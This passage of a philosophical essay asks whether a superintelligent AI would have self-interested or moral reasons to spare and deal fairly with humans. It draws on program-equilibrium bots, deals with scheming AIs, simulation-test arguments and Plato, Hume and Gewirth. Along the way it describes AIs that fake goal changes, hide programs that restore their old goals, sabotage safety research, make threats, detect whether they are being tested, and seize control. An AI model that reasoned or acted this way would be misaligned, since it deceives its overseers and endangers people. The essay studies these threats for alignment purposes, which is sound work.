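Some agents could solve this problem. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1985 that rational players could cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma if each knew that the other reasoned in the same way. In the caps example, Bill and Rose would then be certain to make the same choice. If both give, they get 2 each, and if both keep, they get 1 each, so both should give. Hofstadter called this "superrationality". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes another version of the argument, which compares the players to two good students who reach the same answer to the same sum.

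This is controversial even for players who are very alike, and it helps little between people and an AI, because the two may reason quite differently and the AI chooses after people have chosen.

Barasz and his colleagues base cooperation on inspecting the other player rather than resembling it. In their game, two programs play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each can read the other's code before choosing. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that this is fragile, because the program would defect against a copy whose code contained one extra comment. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs did this, the simulations would never end.

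The program FairBot avoids both problems. It looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. If the mathematics is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each cooperates only if the other does. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove P itself. The argument for two FairBots runs as follows:

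1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, so B is true. In the same way, if B is provable, A is true.
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half separately. So if "A and B" is provable, both programs cooperate, and "A and B" is true.
4. The formal system can itself prove step 3, because it follows from the code of the two programs.
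5. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

A version of FairBot that searches only for proofs up to a certain length also works, if the limit is high enough. The two programs don't have to be written in the same programming language. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) analyses the pair as an equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by switching to another program. If one side switched to a program that defects, the other side's FairBot would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too.

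FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would score more by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. People who would release an AI whatever it intended are unconditional cooperators too. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly imagine a superintelligence deciding that it owes people nothing because they "would've released any old AI".

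Yudkowsky and Soares use formal proof as a stand-in for any reliable way of predicting what another agent will do. They don't expect real AIs to rely on proofs, but they think two superintelligences could find a reliable method. In the bargain over release, only the AI would have to be predictable, because it acts last and could see whether people had released it. But people would have to predict the choices of a mind that didn't exist yet by studying its less intelligent ancestor. FairBot has a much easier task, since its opponent's code is complete and doesn't change.

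### An AI that changes its own goals

As Bostrom noted, an AI might make itself easier to trust by giving itself new goals. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a hypothetical AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. The AI considers promising to look after the programmers, but realises that it would break the promise once it stopped fearing them, and that they probably know this. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and it makes its code easier for them to read. It expects to make more paperclips this way than if they switched it off.

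If the programmers can see the AI's goals and respond to them, the AI can't get the same result by keeping its old goals and behaving well. Miller and his colleagues think that an AI will normally change its goals only if it cares how other agents treat it, those agents can at least partly observe its goals, and it expects the change to serve its old goals. Under these conditions, an AI that doesn't care about people can have a reason to start caring about them. It would then provide the fourth level of treatment and would not want to stop when it became powerful.

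But the AI would do better by faking the change, if it could get away with it. The AI in the story decides the programmers would be too likely to catch it. The formula for the hitchhiker applies here too. If the AI has to give up half of what it could achieve, a real change is worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely as a fake one to satisfy the programmers.

The AI could also make a real change but hide a program that would later restore its old goals. After the change, it wouldn't want them back, so it would search for any such program and remove it. It would probably be more intelligent by then than when it hid the program, which gives some reason to think that a real change would last.

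A later bargain could undo the change more openly. Miller and his colleagues imagine one AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, they both adopt a goal that values paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because the extra thumbtacks will outweigh the lost paperclips. The AI that originally wanted paperclips ends up hating them, after twice agreeing to change its goals.

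People could lose their place in an AI's goals in the same way. The AI could rule out any later change that would be a loss by its original goals, but this would protect paperclips and not people. It would also make the AI harder to trust, since its old goals would still control what it could become. People would want a rule that protected its new goals instead.

Reputation also does less to restrain an AI that can rewrite itself, because if the AI broke a promise, it might win back trust by changing its goals again. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that expected to become the most powerful agent very quickly would have little reason to change its goals in the first place.

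An agent that can change its own goals can use this ability to make threats as well as promises. For example, an agent splitting $100 with another could give itself a horror of getting less than $80, which would make its demand for at least $80 believable. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, imagines someone on a desert island who becomes disposed to carry out threats and uses a bomb to try to enslave the only other person there. If people could read an AI well enough to believe its promises, it could also make them believe its threats.

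### Deals in which people pay last

The AI could instead do its part first, and people could do theirs later. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes deals of this kind with AIs that secretly pursue their own goals and have at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future. Such an AI expects a more capable model to replace it soon, and that model may not share its goals.

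People could offer to fund a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its hidden goals, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for interpreting AIs and could review the records to judge whether this one had kept its promises.

People have to make the offer early, because the AI will demand more as its chance of taking over grows. Suppose the AI has a chance w of taking over, which it gives up if it accepts, and believes with probability t that people will keep their promise. It will accept only if they offer at least w/t of what a takeover would bring it. If w is 1% and t is 25%, they have to offer 4%. If w rises to 30%, they have to offer 120%, which is more than there is to give. An AI with modest wants would accept less. Redwood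 Research gives the examples of an AI that cares about its own comfort or about a near-term cause such as animal welfare.

In these deals, the AI has to decide whether to trust people, which is difficult because its developers control most of what it sees and often deceive it in tests. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* that a company could promise not to deceive its AIs in statements marked with special tags. The company would remove these tags from outsiders' messages, log every use of them, and publish a quarterly report on whether it had followed the policy. An AI might still suspect that the policy was fake, but Forethought thinks advanced models may be able to tell real public discussion of it from an imitation.

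People also have to check that an AI delivers what it offers in a trade. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts the possible offers by how soon people can check them. If an AI demonstrates that it has been hiding an ability, people can confirm it at once. If it offers better safety research, they may need months or years to judge the quality of that research. A promise not to seize power is among the hardest to check, because the AI could reveal one security flaw and save another for later.

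The same article therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments that the AI can verify and people can't easily take back. Such deals don't bind a later superintelligence, but they could protect people from one by showing them in time that they shouldn't build it.

### What contracts do for the weaker side

Courts enforce contracts between people who don't trust each other. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether contracts could also work between AI agents. Two copies of a language model each tried to cross a small board of red and blue squares, giving up one chip of the matching colour for every square they entered. One started with red chips and the other with blue, so they often needed each other's help. They scored points for reaching the goal and for any chips left over. Six models played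 on 80 boards.

In one version of the game, a player could promise to pay for some of the other player's later moves. Without contracts, players failed to make 32% of these payments on average. The failure rate ranged from 1% for the model Haiku-4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, though some players had run out of chips.

The researchers then let the players negotiate contracts before the game. Under the most successful type of contract, the software made the agreed payments automatically, and a player who couldn't pay scored nothing. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's average score rose by 68%, and the stronger player's didn't change significantly.

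The stronger player may not have seen how to exploit its position. In another type of contract, which divided the points for finishing, stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. More capable models might make such offers more often. The contracts also worked because neither player could alter the software that enforced them. People would need an enforcer equally secure against a superintelligence.

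### Agreements made before anyone has won

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers rivals who must enforce an agreement themselves. Its main example is a deal between the United States and China to share future resources, made before either knows which of them would come to dominate. Without a deal, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each side cares about orders of magnitude, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to it as going from 100 to 1,000. The gain from a deal is what remains after each side has received the least that it would accept:

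| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% of the total | 98% of the total |
| 90% | 40% | 60% |
| 95% | 63% | 37% |
| 99% | 91% | 9% |

Both sides therefore do better to agree early. But an AI might want as many paperclips as possible, and it would then value a 90% chance of getting all the resources about as much as a guaranteed 90% of them. People could get at most about 10% from a deal with that AI, because that is their own chance of winning. They should still want the deal, because for most people a guaranteed 10% is much better than a 10% chance of getting everything.

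The two states could enforce their agreement by growing at the same pace and retaliating against small violations. This would work only if each can see what the other has and neither can win by a single secret move. They could also build AI systems or a joint force to punish any breach, but they would then have to inspect those systems. Forethought is more hopeful than not that something like this could work between states. It seems less likely to work between people and a superintelligence, which would understand the enforcing systems far better than people would.

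Forethought also mentions the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. An AI could similarly agree to remain where people could switch it off. People could test this periodically without predicting what a superintelligence would want, though they would need to be sure it had no hidden copies. But the AI would have to give up growing beyond human control, which people had offered it in the original bargain.

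## Caution about stronger agents that may exist

An AI that had outgrown human control might still be weaker than something else. It could meet an older civilisation, or a later AI could overtake it. The world it had conquered might even be a simulation, run by someone who wanted to see what it would do with power. If such agents judged the AI by how it treated the weak, it would have a selfish reason to treat people well, even if people had no power over it. The mathematician I. J. Good, who speculated in the 1960s about machines more intelligent than any human, proposed a similar "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you.

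Hobbes's man of irresistible power did not need such a rule, but an AI could never be certain that its own power was irresistible. Whether following the rule would benefit the AI depends on how likely it is that a stronger agent exists and on what that agent wants.

### What caution would be worth

Suppose that an AI would achieve 1 if it disregarded people and nobody interfered, and that sparing them would reduce this by a fraction f. Let c be the chance that a stronger agent will punish it for cruelty, and r the chance that one will punish it for restraint, perhaps for wasting resources. If punishment costs the AI everything, cruelty is worth 1 − c and restraint is worth (1 − f)(1 − r). Restraint is better when

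c − r > f(1 − r).

Since 1 − r is never more than 1, it is enough for c to exceed r by more than f.

*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) gives some idea of how small f might be. An AI that spared people would lose the use of one planet, but it might lose more through delay, because turning the whole Earth into a factory could let it start spreading through space sooner. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach for good. A delay of five years would make f about one in a billion. If the AI saw no risk in restraint, a two-in-a-billion chance of punishment for cruelty would be enough to make it spare people. If it put r at 1%, c would have to be above about 1.0000001%.

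This assumes that value is proportional to resources, so that losing a billionth of the universe means losing a billionth of what the AI wants. If the AI has modest wants, it might lose nothing by sparing people. It might lose much more if it is in a race. Matolcsi puts the loss from a one-year delay at up to one part in a hundred million if other civilisations are spreading towards us.

The loss would be greatest while the AI was still fighting for control. If avoiding human deaths raised its chance of defeat by one percentage point, f would be about 0.01, which is ten million times as large. Matolcsi accepts that an AI might use weapons of mass destruction to win, even if it planned to treat the survivors well.

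### Why a superior would care about the weak

Bostrom argues in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that stronger agents probably exist. He uses "cosmic host" to mean the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate on the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, the operators of a simulation or a god. One of his reasons is that the universe may be infinite, or large enough that it almost certainly contains advanced civilisations.

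Most of these agents would be too far away to punish anyone directly, but Bostrom points out that they could still have some influence. A distant civilisation could predict how an AI here would behave and, if it expected good behaviour, do more in its own region of what that AI wanted. An AI that understood this might follow the host's norms to benefit.

Bostrom distinguishes prudential reasons for following cosmic norms from moral ones. For example, a passenger in a sleeping compartment may have a moral reason to leave the window open because everyone else wants it open, even if he is strong enough to close it. Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms as far as prudence recommends, but says they might need moral motives to go further.

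It is unclear whether the norms would protect people. Bostrom is mainly concerned with how humans should build AI, and he warns that caring only about human welfare might offend the host. He imagines several ways the host might weigh its members' interests, including one vote per civilisation, one vote per joule of available energy, and more votes for the powerful. People living under a dominant AI would have very few votes under the last two. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea rests on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences and aliens would want and whether they would think alike.

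The host might care how an AI had treated people because that would be evidence of the AI's character. Bostrom thinks the host would probably care more about how cooperative a new AI was than about its goals, and an AI that had wiped out its makers might look like a bad partner. But how someone treats those who can't retaliate is weak evidence of how they treat those who can. Pig farmers, for example, are presumably as honest in business as anyone else. A host able to predict an AI's behaviour would also have better evidence than how the AI had treated humans, and a host made up of AIs that had displaced their own makers might not object to a newcomer that had done the same.

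A later AI on Earth would have even less reason to care. An AI that expected to be overtaken might spare people in the hope that its successor would follow the example and spare it, but the successor would do so only if it feared a successor of its own. The argument fails if any AI can be confident that it is the last, just as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma is undermined when the players know which round is the last.

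### A test run by people's descendants

The superior with the clearest reason to care about people would be one descended from them. Matolcsi traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to a mailing list in 2007. In Matolcsi's version, humans succeed in building a superintelligence that shares their values, settle much of the universe, and then do the following:

1. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
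2. They watch what each AI does after its takeover. It passes if it prevents other dangerous AIs, leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years, and rewrites itself so that it will never harm them.
3. They give each AI that passes ten planets in the real universe. One that fails can expect at best a computer to run on.

An AI that had really taken over would not know whether it was in one of these simulations. If it wanted real paperclips, it would lose very little by failing the test, because it could not make any in a simulation anyway. The plan therefore relies more on reward than punishment. Matolcsi prefers reward on moral grounds and because a clever AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats.

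To see how large the reward must be, let h be the chance that humans succeed, in which case they run N simulations and pay w in each. With chance 1 − h, the AI really wins, and sparing people costs it f. Both w and f are fractions of the real universe. An AI that adopts a policy of restraint gains hNw on average from the simulations and loses (1 − h)f in reality. Restraint pays when

Nw > f(1 − h)/h.

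With f at one in a billion, humans' descendants would have to pay the following:

| Chance that humans succeed (h) | Total payment needed, as a share of the universe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 billionth |
| 10% | 9 billionths |
| 1% | 99 billionths |
| 0.0001% | about 0.1% |

The AI's incentive depends on the total reward that humans offer, Nw, however many simulations they divide it between. This helps to answer a reader of Matolcsi's essay who objected that "Two can play this game", because a victorious AI could run its own simulations to assure its younger self that ruthlessness was safe. Such simulations would not change the calculation for an AI that cared about real resources unless the victorious AI also offered more for ruthlessness than humans offered for mercy. Matolcsi doubts that it would, because some people would give up many planets to save one Earth, while an AI that valued all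 planets equally would not.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, had already criticised arguments of this kind in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, and Matolcsi wrote partly in reply. Soares suggests that humanity may already be almost certain to fail. If success required 75 fair coin tosses to all come up heads, h would be about 1 in 40 billion trillion, and the reward offered to the AI would have to be trillions of times larger than the universe. Matolcsi answers that h should be the chance of success for civilisations roughly like ours, some of which will have been better prepared. That seems reasonable, since the simulators only need to be similar enough to us to have thought of the same plan.

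The descendants would also have to want to keep the promise. Wei Dai, another reader, compares Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich. Matolcsi replies that he is asking for something more like one hundred-millionth of the money, and that a rich adult might well honour that promise. But the descendants would already be safe, and the AI would have to guess whether they would still feel they owed anything to worlds that had failed.

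### Superiors who want opposite things

Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should bet on God's existence, because believers may gain an infinite reward and have little to lose. The many-gods objection is that there might equally be another god who punishes those who believe in Pascal's. Soares raises a similar objection to the simulation argument, asking why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or filling the universe with corkscrews.

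In the first calculation, r represents the opposite gods. They are unlikely to cancel out, because r would have to be within about a billionth of c. But a slightly larger r would count against sparing people as strongly as a slightly larger c would count in favor of it. When the AI gives up so little by sparing people, its choice depends almost entirely on whether c or r is larger, so it needs some evidence about that.

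Agents who fear meeting a stronger agent themselves have a reason to encourage mercy. But an agent looking for efficient servants might prefer an AI that wasted nothing, and a neighbouring civilisation might not want humans to survive and build a second AI. Matolcsi's best point is that the descendants of humans have an unusually good reason to simulate this moment in Earth's history. He hopes that future AIs will read his essay, because it shows that some people would want to run such simulations. He admits that an AI might think of so many possible simulators that it ignored them all, but he finds this unlikely.

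The AI might also have a policy of ignoring tiny probabilities, say those below one in a million. If it acted on a difference of two in a billion, it would have to take countless other demands equally seriously, such as one from a simulator who wanted gold obelisks. The argument is therefore much stronger if the AI thinks a human simulator is a serious possibility.

### Whether the AI would recognise a test

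Soares thinks an AI would know when it had reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation people could run for it. The AI could try problems that are very hard to solve but easy to check, such as factoring an enormous number. If it got the right answer, someone must have had the computing power to find it.

This is a good objection to a test that runs on present-day computers, but Matolcsi's simulators would control a large part of the universe and could, if necessary, build physical planets surrounded by fake stars. They would also fail any AI that started investigating before binding itself not to harm people, so an AI that wanted the reward would have to commit while still unsure.

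The AI might notice evidence that it is in reality without deliberately investigating. If that evidence made reality seem a thousand times more likely, the payment in the formula would have to be a thousand times larger. With h at 10%, it would rise from 9 billionths of the universe to 9 millionths, which is probably still feasible. Stronger evidence could make the required payment too large.

In a related point about human civilisation, Bostrom says that some prudential reasons for following norms may depend on kinds of uncertainty that later disappear. An AI that behaved well only because it was unsure of its position would stop once it felt sure. Matolcsi's condition that the AI rewrite itself is meant to prevent this, but the AI would have to know how to make the change last.

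People could also try to make an AI believe that someone is always watching. Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a worldview for AIs called "Simulation Theology". It draws on an analogy with psychopaths, who according to Habdank behave less antisocially when they have internalised a belief in constant monitoring and inevitable consequences. Such a belief might restrain an AI that cared about no one. But if the belief went beyond the evidence, a superintelligence could work that out, and it would then have no reason to keep acting as though someone were watching.

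### Correlated choices

Caspar Oesterheld's argument for multiverse-wide cooperation (2017) offers an AI a reason to cooperate even if no one is watching it. The argument applies superrationality, the idea that players who reason alike should expect to choose alike, to agents who will never meet. In a large enough universe, an AI probably has many distant counterparts that reason as it does but have different goals. If it decides to help them, it can take this as evidence that they are deciding to help it.

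Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another, in a galaxy it can never reach, wants staples. Each can give up 1 unit of what it wants to make 3 units of what the other wants. If their choices are certain to match, either both help and each ends up 2 units better off, or neither helps. But neither can cause the other to help, and many decision theorists think this makes the correlation irrelevant, so an AI might reject this argument for helping. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that even if reasoning from such correlations does best by its own standard, agents who use it won't necessarily gain more resources than others. Competition therefore might not favour AIs that reason this way.

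The argument also gives the AI a reason to help agents like itself, but humans are not much like it. Soares stresses that an AI of this kind cooperates only to get more of what it wants. Humans who would have built it anyway have given it nothing in exchange for mercy, and they have little to offer now.

Some of the AI's distant counterparts might care about creatures like us and offer the AI something on our behalf in return for sparing people. Soares thinks they would get more from using their resources elsewhere. A civilisation that wants more happy people can support them in its own region, where it doesn't have to compensate a paperclip maximiser for the space. This argument is convincing if the civilisation only wants as many happy people as possible, but less so if it cares, as Matolcsi does, about the particular people who are about to die, because it can't save them by creating others.

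Soares mainly argues against the hope that an AI would give people half the universe. He concedes that a star system would be easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier still, but he expects people would probably get nothing.

### How much a superior would ask for

A superior strong enough to set the terms could in principle demand any of the four levels of treatment, including fair bargains. But the AI would have to guess what the superior wanted, and each further demand would increase f. The safest guess is probably that the superior wants the first level, leaving people alive.

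Even that could mean less than it seems to. Matolcsi would give the full ten planets to an AI that left people physically alive and free, and another ten for improvements that people on Earth didn't object to. He would still give two planets to an AI that killed everyone but ran copies of their minds on a computer, provided the copies were conscious in much the same way. Soares thinks that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who would buy the scans. An AI that wanted to keep its options open with the fewest resources could store the scans and use the Earth for something else.

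## Arguments that do not depend on the weaker party's power

Good's Meta-Golden Rule would give no reason to be moral to an AI that was certain it had no superior. Two older kinds of argument would still apply to that AI, if they are sound, and neither has a premise about how strong the victim is. According to one, wrongdoers damage themselves, even if nobody else can harm them. According to the other, anyone who acts for purposes must grant rights to everyone else who does, or contradict themselves.

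### Plato's answer to Glaucon

Socrates answers Glaucon's question about the ring by looking at conflicts inside a single person. A thirsty man may refuse to drink because he thinks it would be bad for him. Socrates argues that one thing can't both want and refuse the same drink in the same respect at the same time, so the man's soul must have at least two parts, appetite and reason. He adds a third part, spirit, with a story about a man called Leontius, who longs to look at some corpses at a place of execution but is disgusted with himself for it. Leontius eventually gives in and looks, angry with himself, and Socrates attributes that anger to spirit.

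Socrates says that in a just person, reason rules, spirit supports it and appetite accepts the arrangement. Injustice is a revolt by one part against the rest, and he says it does to the soul what disease does to the body. By the end of Book IV of the Republic, Glaucon thinks the question of whether injustice pays has become ridiculous (Internet Classics Archive translation). He reasons that if food, drink and power can't make life worth living with a ruined body, life with a ruined soul can hardly be worth living.

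In Book IX of the *Republic*, Plato pictures the soul as a small man, a lion and a many-headed beast inside one human being. Socrates says that anyone who recommends injustice is recommending that we feed the animals and starve the man. He asks whether a father would profit from selling his son or daughter to cruel masters for gold. Someone who takes gold unjustly makes a worse bargain, he says, because he enslaves the best part of himself to the worst.

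The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains why Plato thinks even a successful tyrant is miserable. The tyrant's appetites have no limit, so he always wants more than he can get. He regrets what he has missed and fears missing more. A philosopher's desire is easier to satisfy, because he wants to do whatever is best in the circumstances, and there is nearly always some best thing to do.

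In 1963 David Sachs objected that Socrates had changed the subject. Glaucon asked why he should act justly, for example by not killing the king, and Socrates told him why he should have a well-ordered soul. Someone might have a calm, well-organised soul and still steal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers two replies. The first is that philosophers who understand goodness as a kind of order may want to create more of it around them, but Socrates says eight times that someone will have to compel them to govern. The second is that a good upbringing may produce both an orderly soul and a habit of treating people justly. This seems the better reply, but it means that someone with an orderly soul and a different upbringing might not be just.

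### Does an AI have a soul to disorder?

An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no appetites for its reason to control, and all its actions would follow from its calculations. It would therefore pass Plato's test for a well-ordered soul even while killing people to use their atoms.

An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would resemble Plato's tyrant in wanting something without limit. But the tyrant is miserable because he feels regret and fear, and the AI might feel neither. Like the philosopher, it would always have a best action available, the one that led to the most paperclips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that a person devoted to money or honour could escape frustration, given a careful education and an orderly society. The philosopher's advantage over such a person is that his success depends less on luck. An AI that controlled its surroundings would have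 that advantage too.

Developers train real AI systems to finish tasks, please users, tell the truth and refuse dangerous requests, and the resulting dispositions may conflict. A system that wanted both to report its mistake and to hide it would be in something like Leontius's position. Morality could settle the conflict by putting honesty first, but any other firm ranking could settle it too, including one that put honesty last. Plato has an answer for human beings because he thinks reason itself desires wisdom and the good of the whole soul, but an AI might reason well without any such desire.

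Developers could try to make Plato's theory true of an AI by building one that considered itself to be doing well only when it acted morally. It would then have a self-interested reason to act morally, however powerful it became. But that reason would come from what the developers had taught it to value. The AI might also think harder than the developers had and conclude that they were wrong about what was good for it.

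### Hume's sensible knave

Towards the end of the *Enquiry*, Hume says that virtues such as temperance and good manners obviously benefit the people who have them, and that justice is the only doubtful case. A "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is generally the best policy but "takes advantage of all the exceptions", cheating whenever the gain is large and the damage to society small.

Hume admits that a man who thinks this reasoning needs an answer will probably not find one that satisfies him. One of the replies he still offers is that knaves who mean to cheat in moderation sooner or later give in to a large temptation and lose their reputation for good. This warning appeals to prudence, much like Hobbes's, and a careful AI could avoid the mistake.

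Hume's other replies would apply even to a knave who was never caught. An honest man can look back on his conduct with satisfaction, and Hume thinks this peace of mind is very important to happiness. The knave, he says, gives it up for "worthless toys and gewgaws", although the best pleasures, such as conversation, study and the beauties of nature, cost almost nothing. That may well be true of a man who cheats to buy a better carriage, but an AI that took people's metal to make paperclips would be getting exactly what it wanted. It would also have no self-respect to lose unless it already disapproved of what it was doing.

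Hume accepts a limit of this kind for people. He says a man who feels no aversion to treachery "has indeed lost a considerable motive to virtue", and we should expect him to behave accordingly. So Hume explains why most people would refuse to become knaves, but he gives someone who is already a knave little reason to be moral.

Hume describes a choice that an AI might actually face. He imagines a man who has full power over his own disposition and asks which desire would be the best foundation for his happiness. Hume thinks the man should choose benevolence. Satisfying any strong desire is pleasant, but benevolence is also pleasant to feel and leaves good memories. Other people also wish a benevolent person well, whereas they are jealous of a greedy person who succeeds.

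An AI able to rewrite itself could make the same change, but it would probably choose its new desire for a different reason. Hume's man is looking for the desire that will make him happy, whereas an AI that wants paperclips would look for the one that would lead to the most paperclips. An agent has reason to keep its present final goals, because a later self with different goals would stop pursuing them. Bostrom calls this motive "goal-content integrity". He mentions an exception for an agent whose final goals include being moved by compassion. That agent would take Hume's advice, since it already wants to be compassionate.

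### Gewirth's argument from agency

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth wanted an argument that would work on someone with no kindly feelings at all. In *Reason and Morality* (1978) he tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that others have rights. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* reconstructs his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows from the agent's own point of view:

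1. I act for purposes, and I regard them as good, at least in the sense of being worth achieving. A burglar regards his burglary as good in this sense.
2. I can't generally achieve my purposes without freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
3. I must therefore have freedom and well-being, and other people should not interfere with them.
4. To hold this is to claim a right to freedom and well-being.
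5. I claim this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
6. So I must accept that every agent has the same right.

Freedom here means controlling one's behaviour through unforced choices. Well-being means whatever an agent needs to act successfully, including life, health and food, protection from theft and broken promises, and the means to develop one's abilities. Gewirth concludes that everyone must act "in accord with the generic rights" of the people their actions affect, as well as their own. He calls this the Principle of Generic Consistency.

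The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly speaking, the argument is meant to prove that every rational agent must think that agents have rights, not that they actually have them. This could make it even more useful for predicting what an AI would do, provided that the AI acted on what it thought.

If the argument worked, an AI would have to leave humans alive, keep its promises to them, and help them when it could do so at no comparable loss to itself. That would secure the first two of the four levels of treatment and much of the third. *Safety without alignment* (2023) concludes that if Gewirth is right, his principle binds any artificial general intelligence as firmly as it binds any human.

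Fuenmayor and Benzmüller's *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) puts the main steps of Gewirth's argument into a form that a computer can check. It stresses that Gewirth meant the move from "I" to "all agents" to be purely logical, with no hidden moral principle. A computer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but not that needing something gives anyone a right to it, if that is one of the premises.

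### From "I need this" to "I have a right to this"

Many critics think the argument fails at step 4. A chess player who wants to win needs her opponent to leave his king exposed, but she doesn't think he ought to, or that he wrongs her by defending it. Similarly, an agent needs other people not to interfere with it, but it doesn't obviously need them to have a duty not to interfere.

Gewirth, in *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, argues by contradiction that every agent must accept that he has a right to freedom and well-being. Suppose an agent denies that he has this right. He must then deny that others ought to leave his freedom and well-being alone, so he must accept that they may take them away and that he may be left without them. But he already holds that he must have them, and he can't give up that belief while he goes on acting. He therefore has to stop denying the right.

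Martin Golding replied that the contradiction is only apparent, because the "must" is about what the agent's plans require and the "may" is about what morality permits. A chess player can say that she must have an open file and also that her opponent may block it. Gewirth answered that he means both words prudentially, so interference is impermissible by the standard of the agent's own needs. But then "others may not interfere" means little more than that interference would be bad for the agent's plans, and a chess player can say the same of a move that blocks her file.

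Golding also suggested that someone who doesn't care about morality might neither claim rights nor deny them, because he doesn't use the concept. Gewirth had raised this objection himself in his book. He says it would be conclusive if an agent could do without words like "ought" altogether, but he argues that nobody can. Suppose something threatens the amoralist's life and only one action will save him. Gewirth argues that the amoralist must think "I ought to do it", then "I ought to be free to do it", and therefore "other people ought not to stop me". Gewirth says this amounts to claiming a right, because the amoralist is demanding something he regards as owed to him.

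This is probably the best reply available, and its first step is sound, since even a paperclip maximiser has to treat some action as the one to take. The difficulty comes when the argument moves from what I ought to do to what other people ought to do. A prisoner who wants to escape may think that he ought to climb the wall, and that it would be convenient if the guard looked the other way, without thinking that the guard has any reason to do so. Gewirth replies that people often claim rights against those who will never recognise them, as slaves did against their masters. But the slaves believed that their masters had a reason to free them, whatever the masters thought. Gewirth has to show that the amoralist must believe something similar, and the prisoner seems able to plan his escape without such a belief.

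A dominant AI could get by without any opinion about what people ought to do. It could guard its computers against people much as a gardener fences out deer without blaming them.

Step 2 is also less secure for an AI than for a person. Gewirth's agent can't achieve his purposes if someone kills or imprisons him, but an AI that could leave its work to a copy may not regard its own freedom as a necessary good.

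### From my right to everyone's

Suppose an AI does claim a right to freedom and well-being. Gewirth has a good argument that it can't consistently keep the right to itself on the grounds that it is superintelligent. The AI claims the right because it needs freedom and well-being in order to act, and it would still need them if it lost half its intelligence.

Andrew Chitty raised a more serious difficulty. The agent claims the right on prudential grounds, because of its own needs, and this may not commit it to granting anything to others. Two shoppers who reach for the last loaf can each admit that the other has just as good a reason to take it, and still try to get it first without contradicting themselves. An AI could likewise admit that people had every reason to resist it and still think it had every reason to overpower them.

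Beyleveld and Bos (2009) reply in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth’s Argument* that logic takes priority over prudence. Agents have to reason about means and ends simply because they are agents, and they have to be consistent whether or not it benefits them. So an agent can't refuse to extend the right to others on the grounds that doing so isn't in its interest. This is a fair answer to someone who accepts that the reasoning applies to others but ignores it for convenience. It is less clear that it answers the shoppers, who have applied the same reasoning to each other and still both want the loaf.

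*Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical* (2018) offers a test closer to Kant's. An agent's reasons for acting must be consistent with the assumption that everyone with the same reasons acts in the same way. Lying whenever it is convenient fails this test, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the lies. But an AI might be the only agent able to gain control of the world with a single lie. "Everyone with the same reasons" would then be just the AI, and people would still be trusting enough for the lie to work. An AI that takes people's metal to make as many paperclips as possible might also pass, because everyone could act for that reason without contradiction, and the AI would want them to.

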